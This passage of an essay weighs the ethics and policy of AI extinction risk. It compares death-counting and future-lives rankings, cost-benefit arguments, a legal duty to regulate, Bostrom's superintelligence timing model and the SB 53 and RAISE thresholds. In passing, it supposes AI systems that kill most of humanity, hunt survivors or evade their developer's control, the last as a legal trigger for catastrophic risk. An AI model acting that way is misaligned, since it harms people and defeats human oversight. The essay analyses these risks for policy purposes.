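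The builders may also wrong people before anyone dies. A man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs her even if the gun doesn't go off. Suppose exposing someone to a 5 percent risk of death without their consent is a twentieth as serious as killing them. Releasing an AI with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would then be as serious as 415 million killings, even if the AI turned out to be harmless.

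If AIs succeed humanity, the ones that inherit the Earth may be the ones that killed its human owners. Many legal systems don't let murderers inherit from their victims, and a rights theorist could likewise deny that these AIs have any claim to the planet. This objection wouldn't apply to AIs built a thousand years later, because they would have killed nobody. They would exist because of the killings, much as people in Parfit's examples exist because of an earlier generation's bad policy, but their lives could still be well worth living.

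## What would the two rankings change in decisions about AI risk?

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A cuts the chance that an AI catastrophe kills 99 percent of humanity from 3 percent to 1 percent. Policy B cuts the chance that AI kills everyone from 2 percent to 1 percent. Each policy leaves the other risk unchanged and raises the chance of peace by the same amount as it cuts its own risk. Assume too that every victim is wronged by someone, so that applying the counting view only requires counting deaths.

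Policy A takes two percentage points off the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 8.217 billion people, which prevents about 164 million deaths in expectation. Policy B takes one point off the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 8.3 billion, which prevents 83 million. On the counting view, A is almost twice as good.

Counting future lives can reverse this. Extinction loses all F future lives, while near-extinction loses an expected (1 − r)F, where r is the chance of recovery. A therefore saves an expected 0.02(1 − r)F future lives and B saves 0.01F, so B saves more whenever r is above one half. The table uses Sagan's figure of 500 trillion for F.

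| Chance of recovery (r) | Future lives A saves | Future lives B saves | Better by future lives | Better by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 trillion | 5 trillion | B, by 50 to 1 | A |
| 0.9 | 1 trillion | 5 trillion | B, by 5 to 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 5 trillion | 5 trillion | neither | A |
| 0.1 | 9 trillion | 5 trillion | A, by 1.8 to 1 | A |

This choice is Parfit's question in another form. Preventing extinction avoids both of his differences, while preventing near-extinction avoids only the first. B's one point is therefore worth the sum of the two differences, and A's two points are worth twice the first difference. B is the better policy exactly when the second difference is greater than the first.

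### Where the rankings conflict

Whether the two views conflict depends on how much more A reduces its risk than B does. If A removes k points for every point that B removes, the counting view favours A when k is above 1.01, and the view based on future lives favours B when k is below 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.9, the views disagree for any k between 1.01 and 10. At r = 0.1, they disagree only between 1.01 and 1.11, so in practice they nearly always favour the same policy.

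After a 99 percent catastrophe, the chance of recovery depends mostly on whether the AI is still in charge. On the figures used earlier, free survivors have a 90 percent chance of recovery, and survivors under a hostile AI keep 0.5 percent of the future's value. A government that cares about future lives should therefore choose B only if it thinks the survivors would have more than about a 55 percent chance of being free. I'm not sure anyone has good evidence about how likely that is.

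Many policies lower both risks. Both views support research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, for example. The two views disagree most about measures that help only after most people have died. Suppose the government considers refuges that would shift one percentage point of probability from extinction to near-extinction. They would prevent only 830,000 expected deaths, and A would prevent 198 times as many. But at r = 0.9 the refuges would save 4.5 trillion future lives, compared with 1 trillion for A. The refuges might save nobody, however, if a hostile AI hunted for survivors.

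### The case from people alive today

Someone who counts only people alive today can still condemn a risk of extinction, because a 1 percent chance of it amounts to 83 million expected deaths.

Counting deaths can even support extreme caution. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses experiments at the RHIC particle accelerator, measures safety by the number of deaths. It considers requiring the yearly chance of catastrophe to be far below one in a quadrillion, though it acknowledges that this would be too strict under some cost-benefit analyses. With today's population, a risk of one in a quadrillion a year means one expected death every 120,000 years.

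Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use a method that governments already apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, and they expect this to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

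- The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 Americans in expectation.
- American agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
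- Discounting that sum at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would be worth paying for even if nobody else mattered. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest step is the estimate that the programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems plausible to me, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. A much smaller reduction would justify the AI part of the programme. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and at their most cautious prices this pays for itself if it lowers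 the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

A rights theorist may object that the calculation puts a price on a life and ignores foreigners. Counting the lives saved worldwide easily meets both objections. Reducing the risk by 0.1 points would save at least 5 million people in expectation, at a cost of no more than $80,000 each.

This argument doesn't depend on how we answer Parfit's question, because near-extinction and extinction both kill more than 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley see that as an advantage. They think a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people today, such as cuts to medical care to fund sealed underground colonies, and that voters would reject it. They also argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. If they are right, a democracy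 would seldom have to choose between the two rankings. The main exception is refuges, which they think governments should fund only as far as living people are willing to pay for them.

The American judge Richard Posner tried a compromise when he analysed the RHIC experiments. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he valued each life at $50,000, which made extinction cost $300 trillion, and then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. *The Black Hole Case* calls his analysis fragile, and the doubling looks arbitrary. It also puts Posner almost exactly between the two rankings, because it gives the lost future the same weight as all the deaths together. If each counts for 100 and recovery is certain, the first difference is 99 and the second is 101. If the chance of recovery is 90 percent, the differences are 109 and 91, and Posner should choose policy A.

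### A duty to regulate

Cost-benefit analysis can show that people would gain from safer AI, but not that anyone owes it to them. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to provide it. Their argument rests on the right to life, which is protected by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and other treaties. Under this right, states must not kill people arbitrarily and must protect them from other threats to life. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect to a natural disaster, so the threat needn't come from a person.

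This could fill a gap in the counting view. If an AI has no duties and its builders took proper care, its killing people violates no rights. But a state that failed to regulate the builders would still have wronged the people who died. The duty also extends across borders, because human rights bodies hold states responsible for serious harm abroad that originates in their territory. People in Kenya could have a complaint against the United States or China.

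The hardest step is from known dangers to uncertain ones. In a case about protecting individuals from attack, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk". Nobody can show that AI poses an immediate risk of extinction. Druzin and colleagues argue that the law now reaches less immediate dangers. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee asked states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and it has since considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. They also rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious and irreversible harm.

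The committee endorsed precaution for environmental threats, and Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI. They admit that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires. Critics object that precautionary rules would sacrifice the known benefits of AI to prevent a speculative harm. In reply, Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the principle who accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

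If the argument works, it binds states and not companies, though states would have to license and supervise the companies. It doesn't give extinction a special status, because a state that ignored a threat to 99 percent of its people would breach the same duty to nearly as many people. The word "irreversible" doesn't single out extinction either, since every death is irreversible for the person who dies. The committee did mention future generations' enjoyment of the right to life, in connection with environmental threats. That fits Feinberg's contingent rights, which protect future people from poisoned land but don't entitle anyone to be born.

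### When the living might gain from the gamble

Leaving out future generations doesn't always favour caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs only the interests of existing people, including what they might gain from superintelligence. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could end ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

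Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at such odds. In his more detailed models, safety research lowers the risk over time, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. According to a reply in the forum thread *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, concern for existing people may be only one part of a more plausible view.

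In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, after which the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. In both cases people get an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Like the counting view, this calculation gives extinction no special status. But it lets some people's extra centuries make up for other people's deaths, which the counting view doesn't. Nozick's point that each person has only one life is a strong objection to this, since those who die get none of the extra years.

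The view that gives more weight to the future supports waiting longer for superintelligence. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them and only deaths matter, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. (His models assume a higher death rate, which would raise this threshold to more than 2 points when the risk is low.) If Sagan's 500 trillion future people count as well, a reduction of about 1 in 8 million is enough.

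Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. A rights theorist would ask whether the patient has agreed to the operation. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her, even if the operation is likely to prolong her life. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but he explains why people would disagree about whether to accept the risk. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch, whereas someone young and healthy has time to wait for a safer one. Each of them could decide separately about ordinary surgery, but a single decision to launch superintelligence would expose both to the risk.

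The theorist can't require everyone's consent to every risk, though. Pilots fly over people's houses without asking, and if one refusal could stop them, nobody could fly. Perhaps people may impose small risks that come with benefits for everyone, while larger risks need some kind of public authorisation. A vote would be closer to consent than a decision by a company's directors, but it would not amount to each person's consent, because a majority can't agree to surgery on behalf of the minority.

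If rights are only negative, people who die while AI is delayed have no complaint, because failing to invent a cure violates nobody's rights. On Sen's broader account, sick people may have a claim to treatments that others could develop. If they do, delay would leave that claim unmet, and the theorist would have to weigh this against the risk of killing people who never agreed to take part.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

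Legislators have set the threshold for catastrophe much lower than 5 billion deaths. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

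- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The second item depends only on what the act would be if a human had done it, so it applies whether or not an AI can violate anyone's rights.

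New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended act has the same thresholds as California's law, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from another law firm, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

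Neither definition has a separate category for extinction. An incident that injures 51 people and one that kills 8.3 billion both qualify. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans some of them, but Druzin and colleagues find that it doesn't directly address human extinction either.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose their own thresholds, which may have several tiers. A company could put extinction in its own tier, but the law doesn't require this.

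A low threshold suits the law's main purpose of making companies disclose dangers early. Any model that could kill everyone could also kill 51 people, so the definition covers the worst cases. It is less useful to a developer deciding how to divide a limited safety budget. The legislature wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it didn't define scale. On the counting view, a risk of extinction calls for about 1 percent more care than an equally likely risk of 99 percent death. On a future-weighted view, if survivors would have a 90 percent chance of recovery, it calls for about ten times as much. The definition might also miss a permanent loss of control in which few people die and little property is damaged.

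### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said the company was trying its best.

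Both warnings appeal to people who are alive now. A 10 percent chance of extinction means 830 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without a view about future generations. If Hubinger had said "99 percent of humans" instead of "all humans", the warning would have been almost as serious on the counting view, with 822 million expected deaths. On a future-weighted view, it would have been only about a tenth as serious if the survivors had a 90 percent chance of recovery. We can't tell from public warnings of this kind which view the speaker holds, because the danger is extremely serious on both.

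Coxon's accusation is also about consent, because people who gamble with someone else's life are risking something that isn't theirs. The same 10 percent risk would easily pass Bostrom's simplest test, because a 90 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth far more than 40 years. Even if Coxon and Bostrom agreed on every number, they could still disagree about whether a company may take the risk on everyone's behalf.

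Some critics think the argument shouldn't depend on extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving private companies so much power over the human future, whether or not they bring about our extinction. This complaint is about who decides, and living people can raise it even if the technology turns out to be safe.

Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, appeal to that future to argue for more effort to prevent AI disasters, as Shulman and Thornley point out. Some people who want AI sooner appeal to it too. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, an essay in the magazine *Prospect*, Mudd describes how vividly some technologists imagine what superintelligence could bring, including humanity spreading into space and perhaps immortality. Extinction is much harder to picture. Mudd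 draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who thought that people can know a technology might kill everyone and still fail to feel the moral weight of it.

The technologists also appeal to the interests of people alive now. Mudd cites the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as an example of the view that hesitation causes preventable deaths. This is a better argument for speed than the one about humanity's future in space, because a ten-year delay would shorten a future of ten million years by only a millionth, while people who are dying now may not survive it.
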